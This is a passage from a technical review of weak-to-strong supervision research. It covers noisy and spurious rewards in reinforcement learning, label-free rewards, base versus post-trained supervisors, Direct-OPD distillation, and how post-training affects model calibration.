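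A later check undermined the result for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined those labels with GPT-5 models and by hand, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the automatic checker had sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. When they trained the same model using only the labels that were actually wrong, its MATH-500 score was 9 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

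Zhu and Kang found no safe level of error. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. This is compatible with a Qwen student still improving at 70%, because a student can improve and still do worse than it would have with correct labels. Rahman and colleagues also used an automatic checker to identify wrong answers, so some of their corrupted labels may have been right.

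Labels unrelated to the student's own mistakes did more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The student's answers should rarely match such labels. Even if wrong labels matter only when they match, though, a few accidental matches could have a large effect, because a single matching answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9.

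Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, which are closer to the errors expected in real oversight. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that had mistakes. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original labels than on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang call these base models, meaning the starting points for training. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, had already had extensive post-training.

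#### Why random rewards can appear to work

If rewards are random, positive and negative advantages should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues show that clipping upsets this balance. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.02 hits its upper bound at 0.024, while a token with a probability of 0.85 can never hit its upper bound, which would be 1.02. Over many updates, the student shifts towards what it already tends to do.

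Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 35.0% for answers in words alone. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. With clipping disabled, random rewards gave no consistent gain. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping and warn that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Clipping is unlikely to explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, who made only one update per batch of answers, which leaves nothing to clip.

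The gains may also be smaller than reported. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its official score or its score on a standardised evaluation. In some cases, the starting model, when properly tested, scored higher than the trained model.

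In Shao and colleagues' own tests, the baseline varied widely with the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default prompt and 68.8% when they added a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. That 19.4-point gain, without any training, is almost as large as the gain from random rewards.

Memorised test questions may explain some of the rest. Random and wrong-label rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, whose questions appeared after the model's training cutoff, weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

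### Rewards from the student's own answers

Label-free reinforcement learning computes rewards from the student's own outputs. With a majority-vote reward, the student answers a problem many times and the most common answer becomes the label. A self-certainty reward is higher when the student was more confident in each token it wrote.

Majority voting works as a reward when the student gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. Suppose it solves a problem in 40% of attempts. If its wrong answers are all different, the correct answer wins the vote and training reinforces it. If half of its attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer wins and training gradually eliminates the correct one.

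Roy and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen2.5 base models. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Student | Untrained | Correct labels | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

The largest model did almost as well without labels as with them, while the smallest model's accuracy fell to zero when majority voting supplied the rewards. Early in training, all the smallest model's answers in a group were often wrong, so the vote rewarded a wrong answer. Roy and colleagues then started it on easier problems and ignored problems where no two answers agreed. Its score rose to 32.8%, close to the result with correct labels, although its accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from 28.8% to 22.7%. All four students were base models,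 so instruction tuning cannot explain their different outcomes.

Rahman and colleagues found further failures when they trained students for longer. Only the maths-specialised Qwen students kept improving under majority voting, and every student eventually collapsed under self-certainty. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving the same final answer, 0, to different problems. In one response it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still answered 0 and received the full reward because all its other attempts had also answered 0.

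*No Free Lunch* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned students directly. Rewards based on the student's own signals improved base models early in training, sometimes as much as correct labels did, but improved instruction-tuned models little. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns. Confidence rewards mostly make a model more consistent in what it already does, and instruction tuning may already have done this.

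### One Llama model in five starting states

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which students learn from weak rewards. Variety in the student's answers did not predict it, since Llama's maths answers were more varied than Qwen's. A better candidate was reasoning faithfulness, which they define as whether the written steps logically support the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. Llama's reasoning supported its correct maths answers far less often than Qwen's did. This would fit with memorisation, because a student can learn to give the right answer without learning how to reach it.

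Faithfulness was less informative in science, where all students scored highly, and on graph puzzles, where Llama and the maths-specialised Qwen model scored similarly. In those subjects, the best predictor was variety among only the faithful answers. OpenAI's o3 judged faithfulness. Two other models agreed with it fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65), but that check covered a small set of answers from one Qwen student and none from Llama.

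To test whether earlier training could fix the problem, the researchers prepared several versions of Llama-3.2-3B and then gave each the same weak rewards on maths. They continued pretraining the base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned both this model and the original base model on solutions to 43,500 maths problems, either with a long reasoning trace or with the final solution only. They also included Meta's Instruct model without this extra training.

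| Starting state | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |
| Base, solutions only | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Flat or falling |
| Base, reasoning traces | Modest gain | No meaningful gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, solutions only | No meaningful gain | Modest gain | No meaningful gain |
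| Extra pretraining, reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

The amount of training cannot explain this pattern. Fine-tuning on traces used about a billion tokens, yet it helped the base model in two settings where 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on solutions only, did not. Traces also made the students' reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. These results support the faithfulness explanation but do not prove it, because training on long traces also changes other things, such as how many steps a student writes before it answers.

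The result for the Instruct model is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 after training on eight problems. The later runs allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. That may have raised the model's starting score and left it less room to improve, but this is a guess.

### Separating post-training from model family

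The Qwen students were base models and the Llama students were Instruct models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to pretraining, and the extra-pretraining results support this explanation. The Qwen and Llama comparison alone would fit equally well with instruction tuning making students worse at learning from weak rewards.

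The five-way Llama comparison removes the difference in model family, but it doesn't establish why the Instruct model failed. That model never received the reasoning traces, so the cause could be its existing post-training or the lack of traces. The lack of traces is the simpler explanation, because the base model fine-tuned on solutions alone also failed. The comparison also had no untouched base model, so it can show that different kinds of post-training have different effects, but not what happens without any.

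Shao and colleagues used the same set of rewards to train base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models and OLMo2-7B. Versions from the same family generally behaved alike. Wrong-label and random rewards almost never helped outside the Qwen family, whether or not the student had been instruction-tuned.

In one case, instruction tuning did change which rewards helped a student. The OLMo2-7B base model wrote no code in its maths answers, while the tuned version wrote code in 98% of them. The tuned model's answers were right 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it. Weak rewards alone did not stop it from writing code, and rewarding answers that matched wrong labels made it less accurate. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only those matching answers that contained no Python, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points.

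In Shao and colleagues' tests, the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, even correct labels, while their base versions improved with almost all of them. The researchers suspect that the earlier reinforcement learning had already produced the available gains. Tulu 3 8B, a Llama model that had also had reinforcement learning on maths, still improved somewhat with correct labels, much as its base model did. If a student doesn't improve even with correct labels, we can learn little from testing it about how well it copes with weak ones.

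The Llama results suggest that the kind of post-training matters more than whether a model has been post-trained at all. Reasoning traces made a large difference to what a 3-billion-parameter model learned, whereas base and Instruct versions of the same Llama model mostly reacted alike to spurious rewards. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, whose post-trained versions did respond differently from the base versions, and there is little evidence outside maths.

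The evidence is weaker still for weak-to-strong generalization, because none of these experiments used a smaller model as the supervisor. The corrupted labels in Rahman and colleagues' runs came from the student's own most common mistakes, and majority-vote labels also came from the student. PGR is undefined without a supervisor's accuracy to compare against. A real supervisor would make some mistakes that the student also makes and some that it never makes, and Zhu and Kang's results suggest that the proportion of each matters.

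Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer, so the student that coped best with weak rewards had first learned from 43,500 verified solutions. People could supply such traces for problems they can check. The experiments did not separate easy tasks from hard ones, so they do not show whether the benefit would generalize to harder problems that people cannot check.

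## Base, tuned and reinforcement-trained supervisors

The supervisor has a training history too, and how much of it reaches the student depends on what the supervisor supplies. It can have one of four roles:

- As a classifier, it gives a label or a probability for each example, after researchers have fine-tuned it on correct labels for the task. Burns and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* both used supervisors of this kind.
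- As a prompted judge, it answers a question such as which of two replies is better, without any training on the task.
- As a writer, it produces example answers that the student learns to reproduce.
- As a scorer, it rates the tokens in the student's own text one by one.

Post-training may hardly matter when the supervisor is a classifier. Fine-tuning trains the base and Instruct versions of a model to predict the same correct labels, and the student never sees any text they write, so differences in tone or length can't affect it. In the supervisor's other three roles, the student learns directly from judgments or text that post-training has shaped.

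A limited search found no weak-to-strong experiment that tests this argument directly by fine-tuning the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model on one task and comparing the students trained on their labels. Two studies offer some indirect support. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025) compared nine models with their Instruct or Chat versions on a Polish-language benchmark, and tuning changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.5 percentage points. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on correct labels raised the accuracy of the two small supervisors by 6.5 and 9.3 points. Training on the task can therefore affect accuracy more than instruction tuning does, though the two studies used different models and benchmarks. After that training, the two versions might still differ in their confidence or in which mistakes they make.

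### Copying weak answers or refining them

When the supervisor writes answers, the student may learn its mistakes along with the intended behavior. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) separated the two by having small models answer general questions in the style of a pirate. The supervisor has to teach the style, but the student already knows more facts. Falcon-7B-Instruct, for example, used the right style but named the wrong actor as the star of a western.

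Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on such answers taught it the style but made its answers much less accurate, and worse supervisors reduced accuracy more. The alternative, refinement, taught the style while keeping accuracy close to the original level. The student was given some of the weak answers as examples in its prompt, answered new questions in the same manner, and was then fine-tuned on its own answers.

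They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak answers and then used it to train GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the original supervisor, GPT-4o-mini scored 3.8 out of 10 for content and 8.4 for style on a set of factual questions. With refinement, it scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style.

The results on maths were similar for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Fine-tuning on weak solutions failed with all three supervisors on both datasets, and often left the student substantially worse than before. Fine-tuning on refined solutions improved the student. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined solutions.

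Somerstep and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model in which the supervisor and the student each start with a systematic error. Suppose fine-tuning fits the weak answers while pulling the student towards its starting point with strength η. The remaining error is then at least

[1/(1 + η)]² × (supervisor's squared error) + [η/(1 + η)]² × (student's squared starting error)

No value of η removes both the supervisor's error, which remains when η is near 0, and the student's own error, which remains when η is very large. Refinement avoids this trade-off because the weak answers only indicate which of the student's existing skills to use. In the model, the risk of picking the wrong skill falls exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that the student already has the right skill, so it covers only elicitation.

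Both students were commercial chat models, although the paper calls them "unaligned" because they had not yet learned the target behavior. Two of the supervisors, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, were tuned. The main text doesn't specify whether the other two, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model, were base or tuned. For the maths task, the researchers had first fine-tuned every supervisor on correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows how copying can harm a chat student, but it can't show whether a base supervisor would do more or less harm than a tuned one.

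### Reasoning training against accuracy

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared base and reinforcement-trained supervisors. The supervisors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained with GRPO. Each supervisor wrote one solution to every problem in a maths training set, and the researchers fine-tuned larger base models on these solutions.

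The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It started at 60.2% and reached 80.2% when trained with GRPO itself.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, all solutions | Student, correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, reinforcement-trained | 32.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement-trained | 59.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| 32B, base | 60.4 | 67.2 | – |

The 1.5B supervisor trained with reinforcement learning and the 32B base model were about equally accurate, but the student learned more from the 1.5B supervisor. On AMC, another maths competition, the 1.5B supervisor was less accurate than the 32B base model (27.5% against 42.5%), yet it raised the student from 40.0% to 52.5%, while the base model's solutions brought no improvement. These percentages are rough because the AMC test has only 40 problems. Increasing the base supervisor from 1.5 to 32 billion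 parameters made no meaningful difference to the student on any of four benchmarks.

Reasoning training therefore mattered more than accuracy in this experiment, but accuracy still mattered, since unfiltered solutions from the 0.5B supervisor made the student worse. Keeping only the correct solutions prevented this but requires an answer key.

A student trained only on the 1.5B supervisor's wrong solutions also improved, averaging 43.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 30.7% before training and 45.6% when trained on all the solutions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that well-structured reasoning can help even when it ends in a wrong answer. However, the student was a base model and may mainly have learned to write longer solutions. In one example, its answer grew from 307 to 984 tokens. A student that already reasons at length would probably gain less.

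### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

A small model's answers reflect both what it learned in reinforcement learning and the limits of its size. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), which Feng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, tries to transfer only what it learned. It has four steps:

1. Train a small model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and keep the versions from before and after.
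2. Have the student write its own solutions.
3. At each position, take the tokens that the student considers most likely and score each one with the two small models.
4. Make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, with a penalty α on drifting from the student's starting point.

The score of a token v, after the prompt and the text so far (s), is

r(v) = log π_after(v|s) − log π_before(v|s)

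The method uses the identity behind DPO in reverse, starting from a trained model and recovering an approximation of the reward behind the training. For a single token, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ student's probability × [π_after(v|s) / π_before(v|s)]^(1/α)

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of writing "Wait" at some point from 0.1 to 0.3, and lowered the probabilities of all other tokens proportionally, from a total of 0.9 to 0.7. "Wait" gets a score of log 3, or about 1.10, and each other token gets about −0.25. If the student already gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5, its target probability for "Wait" becomes 0.79 when α is 1 and 0.66 when α is 2. Imitating the small model would instead lower the student's probability to 0.3, even though reinforcement learning had made "Wait" more likely in the small model.

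Feng and colleagues observed the same contrast in a real student, R1-Distill-7B. It scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, and the small reinforcement-trained model scored 51.3%. Training the student to match the small model's probabilities on the student's own text reduced its score to about 50%, whereas training it with Direct-OPD raised the score to 63.1%.

| Model and training | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
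|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B supervisor, reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Direct-OPD can also save computing time. In a separate experiment, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B and 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The transfer then took 4 hours on 8 GPUs. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore took about half the GPU time of training the larger model directly, and it produced a better 7-billion-parameter model. The paper also compares the 4-hour transfer into Qwen3-1.7B with at least a week of direct reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, but that comparison leaves out the time spent training the small model.

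The method can fail when the student writes text that is unfamiliar to both small models, because their scores are mostly noise on such text. The penalty must be strong enough to keep the student from drifting into it, but weak enough to let the student learn. The best strength differed between pairs of models, so Feng and colleagues adjust it during training. Long answers cause a similar problem. After 40 steps of training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two AIME sets when trained on answers of up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 45.6% for answers of up to 6,000 tokens. A higher average token score did not reliably mean better accuracy.

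All three students were already post-trained, and the small model had learned from rewards based on correct answers. Direct-OPD therefore tests whether a supervisor's limited ability holds a student back, not whether a student can overcome mistakes in the reward.

#### Later tests of the method

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried Direct-OPD on a base student in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*. They scored the text of Qwen3-4B-Base using two versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The student's average accuracy on three maths competitions rose from 13.6% to 31.1%. The method can therefore work without a post-trained student, although some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly.

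*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for Direct-OPD. Park and colleagues transferred reinforcement learning from 4-billion to 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using post-trained models for AIME and base models for two sets of logic puzzles. Direct-OPD averaged 37.8%, while imitating the supervisor gave 45.7%. They were testing a rival method, and they used the published settings for Direct-OPD. They also averaged scores over five points during training, which penalizes methods that improve slowly.

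The two results on imitation are compatible. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the students started far below their supervisors (25.6% against 42.5% on AIME 2024), so they could gain by copying them. In Feng and colleagues' example, the student was already better than the supervisor. Real oversight of very capable models would be more like the second case.

Park and colleagues' own method averaged 60.8%. It trains the student with ordinary reinforcement learning and uses the small model only to decide which part of each update to enlarge. The method enlarges that part whether it runs in the same direction as the change in the small model or the opposite one. The student therefore learns faster where the two agree, and can move away from the supervisor when that earns more reward. But the method needs correct answers for the student's own problems, so it is of little use when nobody can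 check those answers.

### When a better supervisor teaches less

Yuan and colleagues' results fit earlier evidence that a supervisor's ability does not determine how useful its answers are. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had twenty models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. Answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 worked better than those from the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student. Llama 3.1 70B was likewise a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved most when trained on answers from its own instruction-tuned version.

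Xu and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, which they measure by how improbable the answers are to the student before training. Very improbable answers may be too far from anything the student would write. However, language models judged the students' chat quality, and the researchers suspect GPT-4 did badly as a supervisor partly because it wrote shorter answers. Most of the supervisors were also larger than the students.

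Compatibility also matters when neither model has been post-trained. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a mixture of ordinary text and the predictions of another pretrained model, the supervisor. They compared supervisors of four sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens. A supervisor of the same size as the student improved average benchmark accuracy by 4.3% over ordinary pretraining, while one with 8 billion parameters improved it by only 2.8%. A supervisor smaller and less trained than the student still improved it by 1.3%.

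Yang and colleagues found a strong compatibility effect in a weak-to-strong setting. They used the small models' log-ratio to adjust the student's token probabilities while it wrote solutions, instead of training it with Direct-OPD. They then fine-tuned the original student on the solutions that reached the correct answer, and compared this with training it on correct solutions from larger models. The student in the table is Qwen3-4B-Base, and accuracy is the average over the same three maths competitions.

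| Source of solutions | Source's accuracy | Correct solutions | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student guided by 1.7B models | 33.0 | 2,623 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.3 | 3,467 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 3,136 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 37.3 | 2,961 | 25.9 |
| Student without guidance | 13.6 | 209 | 20.8 |

The student learned most from solutions it had written itself under guidance, even though three other sources were more accurate and supplied more correct solutions. As in Somerstep and colleagues' refinement, the weak models influence what the student writes but do not write it themselves. Unlike refinement, this approach needs an answer key to select the solutions.

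### What a supervisor's training stage changes

Reinforcement learning can change a supervisor's accuracy far more than instruction tuning did in *LLMzSzŁ*. It nearly doubled the AIME 2024 score of Feng and colleagues' small model. More accurate supervisors generally helped Park and colleagues' students learn faster, but the supervisors' accuracy did not limit how accurate the students could become. A student that also received correct rewards reached about 88% on one set of logic puzzles, although its supervisor solved only 29% of them.

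Answer style can change independently of accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to follow instructions, its scores kept rising while its answers became short and repetitive, so they used an earlier checkpoint as the supervisor. Students can pick up a supervisor's style by imitating it. Park and colleagues compared 101 features of writing style in five categories, including punctuation and sentence structure. In every category, the student that imitated its supervisor wrote more like the supervisor than like a student trained by reinforcement learning alone.

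The training stage also affects what a supervisor's token scores reward. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, compared three ways of producing scores for Qwen3-8B, which started with an average of 17.0% on four sets of maths competition problems:

- Comparing a 4-billion-parameter model after and before reinforcement learning raised the student to 51.8%.
- Comparing 4-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter models raised it to 23.0%.
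- Comparing one 4-billion-parameter model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong hint raised it to 18.4%.

The reinforcement-trained model was also the only source more accurate than the student, so the type of comparison can't explain the whole difference. But the comparisons did give high scores to different tokens. Planning steps made up 15.7% of the tokens that scored highest in the reinforcement-learning comparison, against 8.6% of all tokens. The comparison of hints put more weight on the final answer. The untrained models, which Yu and colleagues call "base", are the released Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off, so this is not evidence about base models in the sense used here.

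The supervisor's role and training also determine what kind of error the student receives. A classifier can only give a wrong label or probability, but a chat model can put a false statement in an otherwise good answer. Token scores can contain less obvious errors. If reinforcement learning raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the token gets a very high score even though the small model would still almost never write it. Yang and colleagues found that ignoring such increases improved the guided student's results, especially on code.

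In all of these experiments on token scores, reinforcement learning used checkable answers. If researchers instead compared a model before and after RLHF, the scores should reflect whatever the human raters rewarded, including answers they wrongly judged good.

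## How post-training changes confidence, and how confidence affects the student

Soft labels contain the supervisor's confidence as well as its answer. An overconfident supervisor can therefore do more harm than a well-calibrated one that makes the same mistakes. The student's confidence matters too, because one of the best-known weak-to-strong methods reinforces the student's own predictions. Post-training often makes language models overconfident, so it could affect both the supervisor and the student.

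### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

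Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers in three bins.

| Average confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 500 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.14. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this model is overconfident.

A low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The model above is right 69.5% of the time, so reporting 69.5% for every answer would make its ECE zero, but would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher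 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discarding the least confident weak labels requires only a good AUROC, while training on soft labels requires accurate probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Anyone choosing a supervisor will usually have to measure its calibration themselves.

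### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence it states in words, such as "I am 80% sure". Soft labels in the standard experiment are probabilities. If researchers can reach a supervisor only through a text interface, they may be able to get only its stated confidence.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and Instruct versions of six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence in all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. The table gives ECE averaged over the six models.

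| How confidence was measured | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Instruction tuning accounted for most of the increase in every row, and the chat format added a little more. The effect on answer probabilities varied greatly between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

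Base models have a reputation for good calibration, but in this test only their probabilities were well calibrated, not their stated confidence. Some earlier studies found that Instruct models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities, but this test did not.

The Instruct models were also more confident in the same answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A supervisor that rates its own answers may therefore be more overconfident than one that rates the student's.

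### Confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how often post-trained models make confident errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. They gave 22,267 short factual questions to the base and Instruct versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model gave its most likely answer, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in that answer.

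| Model | ECE, base | ECE, Instruct | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, Instruct | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share wrong, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
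| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. That increase exaggerates the loss of calibration, because the Instruct models also gave many more confident, correct answers. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, correct for this. A calibrated model should be wrong in at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. All five base models met that standard, and none of the Instruct models did.

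The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Accuracy fell in all five pairs (from 57.7% to 47.6% for Mistral-Nemo), which by itself would raise ECE. An appendix to the paper gives different figures for several of the same models. For example, Qwen3-8B Instruct makes 924 confident errors there instead of 1,768, and it is more accurate than its base model instead of less accurate. The prompts also differed, because only the base models saw two worked examples. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format, three Instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, but the Instruct models' prompts still had no examples.

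The researchers also followed one Llama 3.1 model through the public checkpoints of Tulu 3. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length is unlikely to explain the trend.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% |

Every stage made the model more overconfident, including supervised fine-tuning, which involves neither preferences nor rewards.

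Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on DPO's loss. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and βΔ is DPO's implied difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the model can always lower it by separating the answers further. Capping the separation made little difference to Mistral-7B after one pass through the data (1,591 confident errors instead of 1,630). After eight passes, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for standard DPO.

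Confident errors are also hard to detect after training. When the researchers sampled more answers to the same questions, 68.4% of these errors kept recurring. Filtering for labels that a supervisor gives consistently would therefore leave many of them in.

### How fine-tuning can repair calibration

More supervised training can also have the opposite effect. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. The table gives averages over seven tasks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability the model assigned to its answer. For the other tasks, it was the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own answer.

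| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the result to what each method optimises. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning and DPO favour better answers without requiring the probabilities to match anything. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration. It is weaker evidence that the other methods damage calibration, because further GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE slightly, and only DPO lowered AUROC.

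Differences in training data probably explain why supervised fine-tuning helped here and hurt in the Tulu 3 checkpoints. Xie and colleagues trained the model on the same seven tasks they tested it on, and the training included practice at judging its own answers. Tulu 3's supervised stage covered a broad mixture of requests, but the test was on trivia. Fine-tuning seems to calibrate a model only for the tasks it was trained on.

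In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, fine-tuning the supervisor should therefore remove much of an Instruct model's overconfidence. Burns and colleagues found that the labels from their fine-tuned base supervisors were typically well calibrated, and a fine-tuned Instruct supervisor's labels might be similarly calibrated. A prompted judge gets no such training, so differences in calibration between base and Instruct models should matter more for prompted judges than for fine-tuned classifiers.

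Fine-tuning can also make a supervisor overconfident. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists hard labels among the reasons classifiers are often overconfident, because they give the model only 0 and 1 as targets. Once a supervisor has memorised its training examples, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. The repair also requires correct labels, which are scarce for tasks that people can't check.

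#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without retraining it. It divides the model's logits, the scores used to compute its probabilities, by a single number τ, usually chosen to fit a set of correct answers. For a question with two possible answers, a τ of 4.1 turns a confidence of 97% into 70%.

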